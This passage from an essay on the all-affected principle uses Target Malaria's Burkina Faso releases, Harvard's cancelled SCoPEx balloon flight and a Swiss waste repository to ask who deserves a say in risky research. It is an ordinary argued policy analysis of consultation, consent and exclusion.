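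The National Academies recommend that engagement help define harms and benefits, feed into risk assessments and give people meaningful input into policy, but they don't assign each of the three groups a fixed kind of say. *Gene Drive Briefing Slides Final* (2017), which summarises the report, lists the values of relevant publics and the researchers' ability to work with local communities among the criteria for choosing a trial site. It warns against relying on a second, "reversal" gene drive as the only way to undo the first. It also advises holding trials in countries that already have the scientists and regulators to oversee them, but none of these recommendations gives a neighbouring country a veto.

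The best-known attempt to put such ideas into practice was Target Malaria's work in Burkina Faso. Target Malaria is a non-profit research consortium whose largest funder is the Gates Foundation, and its Burkinabè partner is a government health research institute in Bobo-Dioulasso. The consortium planned to work up to a gene drive in stages. The first stage used sterile male mosquitoes and the second used males whose offspring are mostly male. Neither type of mosquito carried a gene drive. Malaria kills thousands of people in the country every year, most of them small children, so the people exposed to the experiment were also among those with the most to gain if it succeeded.

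The researchers asked individuals for consent to collect mosquitoes in their houses. They sought the agreement of the village as a whole for the release, after several years of meetings and explanation. They couldn't keep released mosquitoes away from the house of anyone who objected, so requiring individual consent would have given every resident a veto.

Collective agreement avoids this problem but creates new ones. Someone has to decide who speaks for the village, and in many places that choice will favour older men over the women who look after sick children. A person who disagrees must live with the release or move away. One village can also agree only on its own behalf. Relying on its agreement was reasonable for sterile males, which die within weeks and leave no descendants. It would be much less reasonable for a gene drive in a country with six neighbours, because the mosquitoes could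 reach people nobody had asked.

In July 2019, with permission from the national biosafety agency, the team released several thousand sterile males in the village of Bana. Opponents had marched in the capital, Ouagadougou, the year before. The ETC Group, an international campaign organisation, and a West African coalition called COPAGEN argued that people in the area had not been properly informed and that Africans were being used as test subjects. They objected to the gene drive planned for the end of the programme at least as much as to the initial release of sterile males.

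International rules had also moved towards giving more people a say. In 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that, before a gene drive release, governments should, where appropriate, seek the free, prior and informed consent, or the approval and involvement, of indigenous peoples and local communities whom it might affect. Those communities could be in several countries. The words "where appropriate" give each government wide discretion over whether to consult them.

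On 11 August 2025 the team released mosquitoes of the second kind in the village of Souroukoudingan. The authorities suspended the project a week later, and on 22 August the ministry responsible for research ordered Target Malaria to stop all its activities in Burkina Faso. Officials sealed the insect enclosures, and the remaining samples were to be destroyed. Target Malaria, which had never released a gene drive mosquito in the country, said it had followed national law throughout.

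Leaving people out may not be why the project was stopped. The order came from a military government that had taken power in a coup in 2022 and was suspicious of Western-funded organisations generally. It might well have stopped the project however many villages had agreed. Still, critics had complained for years that the researchers consulted too narrowly, and a broader consultation might have won the project more defenders.

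The order also affected a great many people. A family in Bana that hoped for fewer mosquitoes had no more say in it than a family in Mali would have had in a release. If people who stand to gain from a decision have a claim to be heard, as Bengtson argues, then people at risk of malaria had one. The government left out nearly all of them, but hardly anyone described this as a failure of inclusion.

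### A balloon over Saami land

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually with particles high in the atmosphere. Fung and Gray name David Keith, then at Harvard, as one of the scientists promoting research on it. Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. A balloon with propellers would rise to about twenty kilometres, release at most a couple of kilograms of a substance such as chalk dust, and fly back through the plume to measure it. That amount was far too small to change the weather anywhere.

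Harvard set up an advisory committee in 2019 to review the project, chaired by Louise Bedsworth, a Californian climate official. Nearly all of its members lived in the United States. The team had first considered flying in the American south-west, but then arranged with the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation to launch from its base near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. The flight, planned for June 2021, would have tested only the balloon and its equipment, without releasing any particles.

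The base lies in Sápmi, the homeland of the Saami, an indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and part of Russia. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in those countries, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the advisory committee. They objected that the project had made its arrangements without any dialogue with the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish researchers, and that the committee judging it had no member from Sweden, the host country. They also argued that the technology could have catastrophic consequences, and that the prospect of using it would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

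At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. The advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden. No flight took place. Keith moved to the University of Chicago, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment.

The basis of the Saami claim determines who else could make it. It can't have been physical danger from the flight, because a balloon carrying instruments threatened nobody's reindeer, and the Swedish base had launched hundreds of rockets and balloons before. If a person needs a stake in the particular decision to have a say, no Saami herder had a claim to a say over this flight, beyond the ordinary concern about being hit by something falling from it.

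A claim based on land is stronger. Under the United Nations declaration on indigenous peoples' rights, governments should obtain these peoples' free and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands and resources. One can reasonably argue that outsiders should ask a people before using its homeland to launch a controversial programme, even if the launch does no damage. But this argument would no longer have applied if Harvard had moved the balloon back to Arizona, and the Saami Council objected to the project wherever it took place. In a second letter in June 2021, the council and some thirty other indigenous organisations asked Harvard to abandon the project altogether. They refused to approve such work on or above their own lands or in ecosystems anywhere else.

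So the claim was mainly one of principle, though the location gave the Saami Council an occasion to make it and a nearby company to press. The Council objected partly because it believed people should not try to manage the climate in this way, but holding that belief sincerely does not give anyone a right to stop other people's research. It also objected to the physical risks of the technology that the research might lead to. One test flight does no harm, but a whole programme could affect everybody. If the decision was whether to develop solar geoengineering, the Saami had a stake in it.

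The Saami Council had a good case that Harvard should have consulted it before choosing Kiruna for the planned solar geoengineering flight. But everyone has a stake in whether the planet is cooled, and the council's case for ending the research everywhere was no stronger than a Bangladeshi rice farmer's case for continuing it. The farmer has at least as much to gain or lose, and might want the research to continue because the heat is already ruinous. Nobody asked him before the planned flight or after its cancellation.

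Fung and Gray suggest a modest use of the all-affected principle that fits this episode well. They treat it as a kind of tripwire that gives early warning when people with important interests at stake have no influence over a decision. The warning should prompt an investigation, which may show that the real problem lies elsewhere. Here it would have shown the researchers in 2019 that an American committee was a poor judge of a project that involved two kilograms of chalk but had worldwide implications. It would not have shown them how to consult eight billion people about it.

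### Where each project drew the line

| | Swiss waste | Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso | SCoPEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counted as affected | Municipalities around the site, including some in Germany | Residents of the release villages | At first, nobody in the host country |
| By what rule | Nearness, with traffic, landscape or economic ties | Living at the release site | None; a committee reviewed the experiment |
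| What kind of say | A hearing, and a possible national vote for Swiss citizens | Collective agreement, alongside a government permit | None until people protested |
| Who complained | German neighbours, and municipalities that did not want the site | Campaigners who thought the circle too small | The Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups |
| What happened | Licence under review, popular vote expected in about 2033 | Government stopped the work in August 2025 | Flight cancelled in 2021, project over by 2024 |

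Switzerland admitted people to the conferences roughly according to whether the construction would affect them, but reserved the final decision for the citizens whom Swiss law binds. This is close to Eckersley's proposal to supplement existing electorates with a right to be heard. Burkina Faso's arrangement was similar in form, with local agreement followed by state permission, but the state's role outweighed everything else. SCoPEx began with no principle of inclusion beyond expert review, and ended when organised objectors persuaded a single company to withdraw. The objectors therefore had something close to a veto, which no theory in this field would have given them in advance.

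Most of the open conflict arose because people had too little say, or because critics complained that they did. The Saami Council had no seat, the German residents had seats but no vote, and critics in Burkina Faso thought that a few villages were deciding for a region. The Swiss project is the only one of the three still going, and it also included the most people. But the conferences may not be why it survived, since Switzerland already has the waste and must put it somewhere, whereas Harvard and Burkina Faso could stop their projects.

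Over-inclusion caused less visible trouble than exclusion, but its harms would be harder to see even if they were large. An excluded group knows it was left out and can write a letter to object. The people of Stadel lose a little influence or money each time another municipality joins the region, and no single addition is worth a protest. The harms of delay are even harder to see. Low-level waste has been ready for burial since at least 2008 and is still in surface stores.

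Counting complaints is also misleading because it leaves out people who would have gained from a project that others stopped. A child who catches malaria in Burkina Faso in ten years won't know whether the mosquitoes would have prevented it, so neither she nor her parents will complain that the ministry didn't consult them.
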